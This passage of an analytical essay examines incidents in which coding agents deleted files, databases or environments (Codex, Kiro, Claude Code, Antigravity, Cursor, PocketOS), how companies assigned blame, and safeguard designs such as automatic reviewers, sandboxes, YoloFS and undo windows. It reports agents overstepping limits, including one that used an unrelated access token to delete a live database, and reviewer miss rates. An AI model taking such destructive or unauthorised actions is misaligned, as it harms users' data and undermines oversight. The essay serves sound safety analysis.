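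This decision was a latent condition in Reason's sense, because OpenAI made it before any customer chose a permission mode. The small drop in the score doesn't show that the decision caused the deletions, and the test covered overwritten work, not erased home folders. But the first remedy Sottiaux announced in July was to update the developer message, the standing instructions that a product gives its model, and this was a return, at least in part, to the kind of precaution OpenAI had tried to do without.

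It is unclear how much notice customers had. 李 writes that OpenAI released the card two weeks before the model, but the online version is dated 9 July, about a day before Shumer's post. Either way, OpenAI knew of the tendency before these customers lost their files. To learn about it, a customer would have had to read a long technical document, and would have found a reassurance that the rates were low in the same sentence.

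### Who had turned on full access

Users normally turn on full access themselves. In October 2025, with version 0.47.0 of the Codex command-line tool, OpenAI added a warning that appears when they do. One Slashdot reader wrote that anyone who gives an agent full access is at fault, and that Shumer must have changed two default settings, since full access is off by default and Auto-review is on. Another reader agreed that the victims had been foolish but said that vendors had "set them up for failure", because agents come with too many privileges.

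The first reader is right about the default for full access. The claim about Auto-review conflicts with OpenAI's documentation from May, which lists it as off by default. OpenAI may have changed the default by July, or the desktop app may have had a different one. Whether Auto-review was on by default affects how much Shumer chose.

Some evidence supports users who say that full access was the only workable setting, though most of it comes from before July. The user who lost 240 gigabytes described the events in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. He had asked Codex, then running GPT-5.4, to build a small program based on PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool. When Codex began downloading the source code to his C: drive, he asked it to use D:, which had more space. The agent then reported that it could no longer find the program git. Git had disappeared from his computer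 and the deletion was already under way, although the problem looked like a minor configuration fault. He had turned on full access a day earlier because the sandbox had trouble creating files, and wrote that it "was fine initially".

The developer of roborev also turned off a sandbox that was blocking the job. OpenAI conceded the general point in its April account of Auto-review, where one heading reads "Approval friction harms security". By July, however, customers could use Auto-review instead of choosing between constant approvals and no protection. That makes full access harder to justify for Shumer and Lemos than for the Windows user in the spring, unless Auto-review was unavailable to them or failed on their task, which neither man's public account settles.

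Some users may not have chosen full access. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which summarises an article in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI closed a route by which full access could come on unintentionally, and describes this as a key condition of the original incident. Nearly all the blame directed at users in July assumed that someone in full access mode had chosen it, and this report, if accurate, weakens that assumption. The account is second-hand and gives neither the mechanism nor the number of people affected, so it can't show that Shumer or Lemos was among them.

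### Losses that the July explanation does not cover

Codex had deleted files outside project folders before GPT-5.6 existed. On 7 March 2026, a user in Australia reported on OpenAI's forum that GPT-5.4 in full access mode had deleted files from the desktop, several project folders and other places. The student who lost 700 gigabytes from a C: drive had asked the same model to remove unnecessary files from one project. Another forum user had a similar loss on a D: drive after asking Codex to move a cache there.

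These are users' own reports, and some posters may have misunderstood what happened, but the reports appeared on OpenAI's forum, some of them four months before the July deletions. An error that GPT-5.6 made with `$HOME` can't explain what GPT-5.4 did in March. The cases are more alike in how the product worked. Codex had full access and carried out a large deletion without any effective check on the target.

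One participant in the same forum thread argued that a warning lets OpenAI say "we told you" without making the design safe. Moving files and clearing caches are ordinary work for a coding agent, the participant wrote, so the maker should expect deletions to go wrong. The participant suggested protections including confirmation before a recursive deletion (one that removes a folder and its contents), a preview of large deletions, and use of the Recycle Bin by default. The participant also asked for a Stop button that would actually end the running command, which matters because Shumer stopped his deletion too late.

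The September report of a Mac's emptied Documents folder is different because, according to its author, nobody had turned off a safeguard. The author's friend, who lost the files, had asked the agent to fill in a spreadsheet with a list of research papers. The author says the session log contains no command to delete or move the documents.

The author also says the Mac's Trash changed five seconds before the app created its own folder and started the first conversation, before the agent had run any command. If the log is accurate, neither full access nor a model error caused the loss. The author suspects the app's setup process, but OpenAI has not confirmed the account, and a coincidence or another program could explain the loss.

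### The repair in August

In July, Sottiaux promised a detailed post-mortem. He also said OpenAI would guide more users towards safer permission modes and add safeguards to the harness, the program that runs the model's commands. By 20 August, OpenAI had made changes, which two secondary sources describe differently.

According to Renascence, Codex now checks the target of any deletion command before running it, so it can't act on folders outside the intended scope. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* describes less absolute measures. OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system environment variables such as `$HOME` for temporary work, strengthened its automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and added safety training to discourage destructive behaviour.

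The accounts are compatible if the stronger automatic checks include a check on the target. But a guarantee that Codex verifies every deletion would protect users much more than a better detector of risky commands, which can miss some. Without OpenAI's technical description, it is safer to rely on the more cautious account. A check on file deletions would also have done little to protect Lemos's database, which the model emptied by running tests.

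Most of these measures protect people who stay in full access mode. OpenAI changed the instructions, the training and the checks, when it could have blamed users for the deletions and only added a stronger warning. These changes fit Sottiaux's view that the deletions should not happen even in that mode.

### Amazon's Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, failed in one region in mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tool had caused an outage, and Amazon replied that a user had caused it.

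GeekWire reports that four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times the interruption lasted 13 hours. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention, and called this outage and another one "small but entirely foreseeable".

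Amazon answered in February 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The role involved gave more rights than it should have, and the company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries.

Amazon called the involvement of AI a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. It said that its AI tool Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

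Amazon accepted that an AI tool was involved, and its published statement did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. It called the claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false", but the Financial Times reported that the company had acknowledged a second event and said only that it did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon. By that account, the dispute is about which part of the company the event happened in.

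It is also unclear which safeguard was off and who had turned it off. The broad permissions Amazon cited explain why the deletion could succeed, but not why nobody stopped it. Either Kiro asked for authorisation and somebody approved the deletion, or it didn't ask because somebody had changed the default or given it a standing permission. These possibilities call for different remedies, since an engineer who approved the plan made a decision about this deletion, while one who had waived approval may never have seen it.

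Amazon also did not say who had configured the role. The "user" in "user error" could be the engineer who ran Kiro or an administrator who had set up the account months before. A role with too many rights is a latent condition in Amazon's own access system, and the company described it as a user's error. Somebody did make that error, but Amazon's label does not explain why its permission checks had not found it.

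The argument that any tool could have caused the outage is partly right. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion regardless of who or what attempted it, so changing access control is a sensible fix. But an engineer with the same rights might have looked for a smaller repair than deleting a live environment, or hesitated before typing the command. The outage required both the rights and the agent's plan to delete the environment, so describing the agent's part as a coincidence omits one of the causes.

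Amazon had a commercial reason to make that distinction. It sells Kiro to customers, and AWS earned $12.5 billion in operating income in the preceding quarter. Blaming user error protected Kiro more than it protected Amazon, because the user was an Amazon employee. The Financial Times's sources were anonymous, which makes their account harder to check, and employees may have had their own views about Amazon's push to adopt the tool. According to Engadget, managers were closely tracking whether staff met the target of 80% weekly use.

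Two months before the Kiro outage, Amazon had blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour AWS failure that disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services. So the company was willing to fault its own automation when a defect in it had clearly triggered the failure. In the December Kiro outage, it could point to an employee's permissions instead.

Amazon's remedy went well beyond correcting one employee's role. The company said it had introduced numerous safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, so a second person must agree before anyone, with or without an agent, can get access to change a live system. By adding that rule, Amazon treated the outage as a failure of its own controls, regardless of how its public statement described it.

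How well the rule works will depend on what reviewers see and how many requests they receive. A reviewer who approves broad access for a week can't know which commands an agent will run in that time. An Amazon engineer quoted in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) said colleagues were becoming so reliant on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". That remark concerns code, not access, and requests for production access should be less frequent than code changes. Still, approval by a second person is weaker protection than a role that can't delete the environment.

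### Amazon's different wording in March

In March 2026, a similar story emerged about a series of failures on Amazon's shopping website and app. According to Nolan, CNBC and the Financial Times had seen internal documents that cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference to AI before the staff meeting about the outages.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the one that involved an AI tool, it said, its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact" than it should have had. Amazon still called the mistake user error, but this time it also acknowledged a fault in its own systems.

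According to Amazon's own description, an AI tool drew an inaccurate recommendation from an outdated internal wiki, an engineer followed the recommendation, and Amazon's systems let the effects spread. Amazon summarised the cause as "unrelated to AI". That is hard to reconcile with its description, although it could fairly say that AI was not the only cause or the easiest one to fix. An engineer relying on the wiki directly might have made the same error.

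Rasmussen observed that analysts stop at a cause they recognise, and this applies to each link here. Someone responsible for documentation would stop at the wiki, a critic of AI at the recommendation, and a manager at the engineer. Amazon's choice of the last link has an advantage, because limiting how far one change can spread also protects against errors from all the other sources.

The company said it had addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance. It denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. This doesn't contradict its February announcement, because the earlier rule applied to production access at AWS, while the March incidents happened in the retail business. Still, Amazon announced a structural control after the outage it blamed on a user, but staff guidance was the only specific measure it named after the one in which it admitted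 that its systems had let an error spread.

Without the underlying incident reviews, outsiders can't tell why the reference to AI was deleted. Somebody may have removed an embarrassing finding or corrected an overstatement in a draft. In its statement, Amazon disputes press reports that AI-written code caused several outages, but it doesn't mention the deleted reference.

### Alexey Grigorev's course database

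Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a new website when he noticed that the tool had started to destroy the site's live environment. It took down the network, the services and a database with years of course data. According to Nolan, a small setup mistake on a new laptop left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, so it erased the live system. Grigorev later restored his data with help from AWS support.

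He blamed himself, writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that, by letting it both make and execute the changes, he had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. He told Nolan he hoped other people would learn from his mistakes and build safeguards into their work. Anthropic had not responded to Nolan's request for comment when the article appeared.

Grigorev gave up the safeguard of reviewing the agent's proposed changes before it carried them out. Nolan mentions that Claude Code lets users require permission for particular actions, and that some programmers prefer to let the agent act alone to save time. She does not establish whether Grigorev had turned on bypass mode, written a broad allow-rule or approved the commands without examining them. His description fits any of the three, so the case is poor evidence about bypass mode in particular.

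Grigorev's explanation also differs from Nolan's account of the root cause. Grigorev emphasised his decision to delegate, while Nolan emphasised the faulty setup on the laptop. The setup explains why the automation targeted the wrong system, and the delegation explains why nobody noticed in time. Correcting only one of them would leave Grigorev open to another accident, since a new laptop is far from the only way a program can get the wrong information about what is live.

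Self-blame is somewhat credible because it goes against the speaker's interest, whereas a company that blames a user protects itself. However, it is not independent evidence. Grigorev and Steve Yegge both knew the outcome when they judged their own decisions, so they are subject to hindsight bias, as spectators are.

Blaming the operator is a more complete explanation here than at Amazon, because Grigorev seems to have made most of the decisions about the site's infrastructure as well as running the agent. He could therefore have changed many of the latent conditions, such as the agent's access to credentials that could destroy the live system and his reliance on AWS support for recovery. When he said he had removed the safety checks, he was describing how his system was set up as well as what he had done.

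Grigorev could not control that Claude Code let a destructive operation on live infrastructure go ahead, or that AWS accepted it. Deleting old servers is routine, so a vendor can't always know that a customer wants to keep one, but it could make permanently destroying a database harder than removing an empty duplicate. Grigorev addressed his public lesson to other users, so he didn't ask vendors for this change. He urged users to build safeguards into their workflow, which is a stronger remedy than resolving to be more careful, but each of them has to do it alone.

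### Antigravity and the wiped D: drive

When Antigravity wiped Tassos M's D: drive in late 2025, other Reddit users blamed his choice of Turbo mode, while he blamed both himself and Google. He also warned others not to use the mode. A Google spokesperson told The Register that the company was investigating.

The parties agreed about the setting but disagreed about what a user could reasonably infer from it. A professional programmer may read "executes commands without asking" and immediately think of commands that could destroy a disk. A photographer who wants his pictures sorted may think it means the program will finish faster. The name Turbo encourages the second reading, unlike OpenAI's `danger-full-access`. Google made that misunderstanding more likely by marketing the product to hobbyists.

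Blaming Turbo mode also ignores that the command could reach the root of the drive and that it bypassed the Recycle Bin. Limiting the command's access would have confined the damage to the project. Sending the files to the Recycle Bin would probably have let Tassos recover them, even if he had been careless. He recovered most of them from copies he had made on another drive, which helped him more than anything in the product did.

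A warning was the only remedy he could offer. It may have persuaded some people to keep their prompts on, and the publicity gave Google a reason to look into the case. But his advice mainly helps people who hear it before an accident. About eight months later, Shumer lost his home folder to a different company's agent when another clean-up command hit the wrong target. Reason would have expected such a recurrence if the circumstances were causing the losses more than any one user's carelessness. Two cases are too few to establish this, and both men had chosen to work without prompts.

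### The explanations beside the remedies

In the Antigravity, Shumer and Grigorev cases, the agent was doing routine cleanup (clearing a cache, removing a temporary folder or tidying up duplicates) and deleted the wrong thing. According to the Financial Times, Kiro deleted the environment it meant to delete, but the plan was bad.

The difference affects which remedy would work. A check on the target can catch a cache-clearing command that points at a whole drive, but it won't stop an agent that correctly identifies a live environment and has permission to delete it. To prevent that, a company needs narrower permissions or a person who can reject the plan. A ban on all deletions would prevent both, but it would also make an agent useless for much of the work people give it.

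| Incident | Safeguard missing, and who removed it | Public explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, July 2026 | Sandbox and prompts; usually the user, though full access may sometimes have come on unintentionally | OpenAI: a model error, mostly in full access mode, that should not happen even there | New instructions, stronger checks on deletions, safety training, and closure of the unintended route, according to secondary accounts |
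| Kiro, December 2025 | Limits on a role's permissions; Amazon did not say who configured it | Amazon: user error. Financial Times sources: engineers let the agent act without intervention | Mandatory peer review for production access, among other safeguards |
| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | Limits on how far one team's error could spread; no sign that anyone turned them off | Amazon: user error that its systems allowed to spread | An unspecified fix and updated internal guidance |
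| Grigorev, reported March 2026 | Human review before execution; Grigorev, though the exact setting is unclear | Grigorev: he relied too much on the agent | Data restored with AWS's help; advice to build safeguards into the workflow |
| Antigravity, late 2025 | Permission prompts; the user, by choosing Turbo mode | Reddit users: his choice. Tassos: partly his choice, partly Google's design | A warning to other users; Google said it was investigating |

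## How the explanation chosen changes the design of the tools

If a company blames the user after an agent deletes someone's files, it can issue warnings, give dangerous settings alarming names, improve its documentation and train people. If it blames its own design, it can cut needless prompts, choose safer defaults, add limits that apply in every mode and make actions reversible. Most companies do some of both, but only the design changes protect a user who never hears about the accident.

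Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, treated one unwanted deletion as both a design fault and a matter of user settings. When a user reported that its agent had left the project and deleted a local Documents folder, an employee replied in the forum thread *Critical incident* that this was a known issue. Cursor's protection for files outside the project covered its editing tools but not deletion commands in the terminal, and the Windows version had no equivalent of the Mac sandbox. The employee's first recommendation was to turn off Auto-Run Mode or restrict it heavily.

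Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes the other approach. The company had noticed that users wrote overly broad allow-rules, including rules for commands that look harmless, such as `find`. It built a sandbox for Macs in which the agent runs commands without approval prompts or network access, rather than teaching users to write narrower rules.

The forum advice was still worth giving, because the user could follow it that afternoon, while a new sandbox takes far longer to build. But the advice helped only the people who read the thread.

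### Why workplace safety ranks warnings low

Occupational safety specialists rank protections in a "hierarchy of controls", from removing a hazard down to giving workers protective equipment. The agent examples in this table are rough equivalents.

| Level | In a workplace | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using the dangerous process | Give the agent no credentials for the live database |
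| Substitution | Use a less toxic chemical | Let the agent work on a copy of the database |
| Engineering controls | Machine guards, interlocks | A sandbox, or a hosting service that delays deletions |
| Administrative controls | Warnings, procedures, training | Alarming flag names, documentation, a rule to read every prompt |
| Protective equipment | Gloves, goggles | Backups that each user has to set up |

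The US workplace safety institute NIOSH ranks engineering controls above administrative ones in *Hierarchy of Controls* because they remove the hazard at its source. A warning leaves the hazard in place and relies on every person to avoid it every time. According to the training company OSHAcademy, warnings can also stop working as people learn to ignore them. Southern Utah University's *Hierarchy of Controls* adds that administrative controls may be cheap to set up but can be very costly to sustain, and that they demand significant effort from the workers they protect.

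Permission prompts are hard to classify as either engineering or administrative controls. The software stops the command, as an interlock stops a machine, but a tired user can let it run with one click. Since the protection depends on the user's attention, a prompt works more like an administrative control. An automatic reviewer is closer to an engineering control because it doesn't get tired, but it makes errors that a machine guard doesn't.

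Software designers can often delay when an action becomes permanent, which gives users time to undo it. The hierarchy of controls used in factory safety has no good counterpart to undo, because an injury such as a severed finger can't be reversed.

The ranking is a rule of thumb, and a badly made engineering control can be worse than a sensible procedure. Roborev's developer switched to full access because the sandbox broke its code reviews. The worksheet in *Identifying Hazard Control Options*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, has a column for the new hazards each control creates, and designers of agent safeguards need to record these too.

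### How the automatic reviewers work

The main redesign for reducing needless prompts is an automatic reviewer. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode immediately runs edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. The reviewer checks most other actions in two stages. The first is quick, gives only a yes or no, and is biased towards blocking. The second is slower and rechecks the flagged actions, allowing those that seem harmless.

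Anthropic measured both stages in the first half of 2026, when the reviewer ran on its Claude Sonnet 4.6 model. The quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees' work. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%.

But the full system also missed more dangerous actions. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the quick stage missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. Anthropic accepted about five more misses in those 52 cases to avoid about 810 false blocks in 10,000 harmless actions.

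The choice makes sense if hundreds of needless blocks would drive users back to bypass mode, where the reviewer would catch nothing. It would be a bad choice for people who would have tolerated the interruptions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A false block therefore usually leads to just one more attempt, and the agent can keep working while the user is asleep.

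OpenAI's Auto-review has less to judge because it reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues write that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, so OpenAI has a separate agent decide whether to approve each request. After the seven denials in their snapshot, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

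The companies have published several error rates, which come from different kinds of test.

| Reviewer and date | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first half of 2026 | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Claude Code, first half of 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Dangerous commands planted in testers' sessions | 11% |
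| Claude Code, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 7% |

The 17% figure is the only one here based on real overreach, but it comes from the smallest sample and predates later improvements. The 7% figure was 12% before Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Apollo had shared only some of its attacks with Anthropic. Among the attacks it had not shared, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The improvement therefore probably extends beyond the examples Anthropic had seen. None of these tests measures how often a reviewer fails in ordinary use, where most dangerous actions are accidents and nobody labels them afterwards.

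### A sandbox that lets ordinary work through

A working sandbox blocks every forbidden write, including those a reviewer would have misjudged, but people turn it off when it blocks their work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files and identifies a poorly fitting sandbox as one cause in 41 of them. Sandboxes had blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. Many products then offer to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox altogether.

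In *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, a Cursor user wrote that approving every command was too annoying, running everything was unsafe, and the sandbox wasted time because so many things failed in it. The user wanted to keep the allow list without using the sandbox, but Cursor's settings didn't permit that.

Designers can reduce the friction by restricting only what is most dangerous. According to OpenAI, the default Codex sandbox restricts writing and internet access but lets the agent read files almost anywhere. The same limits apply to every program a command starts. Broad read access lets a build find the libraries it needs, but it also exposes passwords stored elsewhere on the computer, which matters much more once the user turns on internet access.

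The other improvement is to make exceptions for single commands, so that one failure doesn't lead the user to turn off the sandbox for the whole session. Codex asks to run a single command outside the sandbox, and Auto-review can decide whether to allow it. Cursor now recommends a similar arrangement, also called Auto-review, as the "safest useful setup for most people". Commands on the user's allowlist run immediately, other commands run in the sandbox where possible, and a classifier checks the rest.

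A safer default can still harm users if they misunderstand it. In *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, a Cursor employee confirmed that sandbox mode doesn't apply the list of permitted commands and agreed that the settings screen makes it look as if it does, so users could write rules without realizing they have no effect.

Another user reported in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* that the editor kept returning to Auto-review after they had chosen the stricter Allowlist mode. They noticed this on 30 June, when commands began to run without approval and one deleted a database. They said they had restored the setting at least ten times since. The cause is unknown, but if this single report is accurate, a default meant to protect most people removed a protection that a careful person had chosen. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August,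 it did not change fixed defaults and said it might ask other users who had set their own default whether they wanted to switch.

### Limits set by an administrator

An employee deciding whether to keep a safeguard on may bear only a small part of the loss if something goes wrong. An administrator acts for the employer, who bears more of that loss, and sets the limits in advance, without the pressure of a failed command and a deadline.

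Administrators can choose the mode Claude Code starts in and can also remove auto mode completely, according to Anthropic. Garner Health, a health technology company, used these settings to give all 550 employees auto mode, which replaced allow-rules that people had maintained by hand. But a default only determines how a session starts, and users can switch modes from the keyboard.

Anthropic's reviewer also has stricter rules, called "hard denies", for actions it should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. Administrators can add their own. A user who needs to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. That is a sensible obstacle for a rare task, but it means hard denies don't apply in every mode, unlike Claude Code's ordinary deny rules.

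Administrators can also get the limits wrong. An administrator who never uses the agent may not notice that a rule blocks routine work, and employees will then look for a way round it. ISO 14119 gives designers a method for reducing the motivation to defeat a safeguard, which would help here. Administrators could apply it by trying the staff's common tasks with a limit switched on before finalising it.

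### YoloFS and changes that can wait

YoloFS, a file system built by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research and Iowa State University, lets the agent run a command before the user approves it. It records what happened to the files and keeps the changes provisional until the user accepts them. Usually, the user is asked to approve a command before anyone knows its effects.

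*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes the process:

1. The agent works through a layer on top of the computer's real files. When it edits or deletes something, YoloFS stores the change separately, so the agent sees the new state while the original stays on the disk.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
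3. If the agent finds something wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another method.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't commit its own work.

On a Linux machine with YoloFS, an agent that ran `rm -rf` on the home folder would see an empty folder, but the user's documents would remain on the disk. Undoing changes can't protect a password that a program has already read, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. The user's answer applies to the file, so it covers every command that might try to read it.

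The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a program meant to check code for errors also deleted source files. Without being told to look for such damage, Claude noticed and reversed the unexpected changes in 8 of the 11 tasks. In the other three, it accepted them as a normal part of the job. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. Those changes were still provisional, so a user could have rejected them.

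Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user about the other. This comparison is good evidence that agents handle hidden damage better when they can see what a command did. But the projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a deleted file is much easier to spot in a project that small than among thousands of legitimate changes.

The last three tasks also depend on a person reading the final list. One review per session is less tiring than hundreds of prompts, and a list of deleted files is easier to understand than a shell command. But a user who has approved 50 clean sessions may approve the next without looking, as users do with prompts.

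On 112 routine tasks, users had to respond 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times with Claude Code alone, and the success rates were about the same (99% and 98%). Codex, which uses a sandbox, also needed 0.4 responses per task and completed every task, so a good sandbox can reduce interruptions as much as YoloFS does. YoloFS also protects the files inside the project, which a sandbox leaves exposed.

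The study behind the design gives qualified support for changing the tools. The researchers attributed 218 of the 290 reports at least partly to the harness around the model, 168 to the model and 105 to the user's review, with many reports in more than one group. In 80 reports, a setting such as YOLO mode had approved the action automatically. The harness count may be inflated, because most of the reports came from GitHub, where people go to complain about software, and researchers building a new safeguard may readily count the lack of one as a cause. Even so, the overlap between groups is consistent with accidents in which a user's choice, a model's error and a missing limit all played a part.

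### PocketOS and the protections a host controls

YoloFS protects files on the computer where the agent works. It can't restore data that an agent deletes from another company's servers, as happened to PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the cloud company that hosted them.

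In his post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, writes that Cursor was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. By his account, the agent ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to request the deletion. The volume held the live data, and the whole operation took nine seconds.

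Crane does not report that anyone had switched off a safeguard, or say which run mode Cursor was in. If Cursor asked for approval, somebody gave it; otherwise, somebody had probably chosen a mode or a rule that let the command run. He describes reliance on written instructions, both Cursor's own and the project's, that prohibited destructive actions. The instructions were still in place, but they didn't stop the agent.

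The agent's "confession" quotes the instructions, so it is some evidence that the model received them. It is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model asked for an explanation will produce a plausible one whether or not it is true.

Several protections at Railway were missing or hard to use. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account, that customers who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. It also removed the volume's backups from the customer's view. Railway eventually recovered the data, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Crane still didn't know whether it could, and he had restored a three-month-old copy.

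Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete data. He says that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to a workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating a token made the broadest kind the easiest to get. Both could be largely right, because Crane wanted to limit the actions a program could take within a project, while the tokens Abdelwahab describes limit which workspace or project it can reach. A token limited to PocketOS's live project might still have been able to delete its database.

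Some settings on the agent's side might have prevented this deletion. A sandbox without network access would have blocked the request. Anthropic's reviewer is meant to stop an agent that looks for other credentials after an error, and a user reading a prompt might have noticed the word `volumeDelete`. But none of these could restore the volume once Railway had accepted the request, and none would apply to a faulty script or an intruder with the same token. Only Railway could provide an undo period that covered every program using its API.

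Railway had an earlier chance to do so. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume through the same API. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told the customer that the deletion was permanent, pointed to the documentation that said so, and explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. This was accurate, but deletions through the API still could not be undone. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour window. It announced the change on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), describing it as protection against "a runaway script or an overeager agent". Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so he could probably have had his data back the same afternoon if Railway had made the change after the first loss.

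Publicity, rather than a different view of the cause, may have changed Railway's response. Crane's post drew a great deal of attention, and public embarrassment can get a problem fixed when a support request can't. Some customers still blamed the user. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread sungkhum started about the case, one reply said that anyone who didn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did" should be fine. Keeping such keys out of ordinary files is good practice, but it requires every customer to know what each key can do, and Crane didn't.

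Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete, such as a text message to the owner. Railway's undo period doesn't interrupt routine deletions, so nobody has a reason to turn it off. But somebody who deletes a volume on Friday evening and notices on Monday morning is too late to undo it, and even when the deletion can be undone, the service is down until the owner restores its data. The delay can also confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer called meirelon saw deleted volumes still on the list, assumed the deletion had failed and kept sending the request.

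Railway's other controls would not all have helped. Administrators can turn on Guardrails, which prohibit certain actions for everyone else in a workspace, but when Abdelwahab wrote, only two of these policies existed, and both concerned public network access, not deletion. Railway also offers AI tools a separate connection with short-lived permissions and a fixed set of operations. Narrower tokens are still worth building, because an agent that finds an old token on the disk can bypass that connection, as PocketOS's agent bypassed the safeguards in the dashboard.

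NIOSH notes that eliminating a hazard is inexpensive at the design stage and hard later. This fits the case well, because customers had written deployment scripts that relied on Railway's API carrying out any authorised request at once. Delaying a deletion changes little for these scripts, but removing permissions from existing tokens could break many of them.

### Objections to the redesigns

Willison doubts that one model can be trusted to guard another. When Anthropic announced its new default in August 2026, he pointed out that auto mode would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the 1,053-tester study. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. He was even more determined to keep harmful tools and data out of agents' reach because the best models had proved so good at getting through firewalls.

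The companies largely concede the point. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security" and do not expect systems of this kind to provide one. The disagreement is mainly about what to compare a reviewer with. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands a month and one in 5,000 is dangerous. Without a safeguard, two dangerous commands would run each month. With a reviewer that misses 17%, one would run about every three months. That is a large improvement over bypass mode, but a company can't accept losing its customer database every three months. For that kind of asset, removing access, as Willison prefers, is plainly better, and it also ranks higher in the hierarchy of controls.

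Some agents, such as those that repair live systems, can't be isolated from the systems they work on. For these agents, a reviewer, a role with narrow permissions and a way to undo mistakes may be the best protection available.

Safer tools may also encourage riskier use, an effect known as risk compensation. Rasmussen had a similar worry when he doubted that a wider safety margin would last. A simple calculation shows how much extra use would cancel the benefit. If a reviewer stops a share s of dangerous commands and people respond by running k times as many commands, accidents fall only if

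k × (1 − s) < 1

With a 17% miss rate (s = 0.83), people leaving bypass mode would have more accidents than before only if they ran almost six times as many commands. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests. If commands rose by the same proportion, accidents would still fall by almost 80%. The 25% is a rough guide, because people who adopt auto mode may have been more productive already, and an agent can run many more commands without finishing more work.

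By contrast, someone who used to read prompts carefully and caught 88% of dangerous commands, the rate for obviously destructive ones in the browser game, would do worse with this reviewer even without running any extra commands.

People can also take more risk by giving the agent access to more valuable things. Someone who trusts auto mode might connect it to a live database for the first time, which could make an accident a hundred times more damaging even if the number of commands stayed the same. Researchers could check for this by comparing the credentials users gave their agents before and after the August change. In the meantime, a hosting company's undo period and narrowly scoped tokens limit the damage however confident the user has become. Undo can also make users careless, but an error does much less harm when it can be reversed.

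Expert users object that they need a mode without restrictions. They have a good case when the agent runs in a disposable container, where a second sandbox may break things without adding protection, or when they are testing software that has to change the system. If a vendor removed bypass mode, some of them would probably modify the tool or switch to a competitor's.

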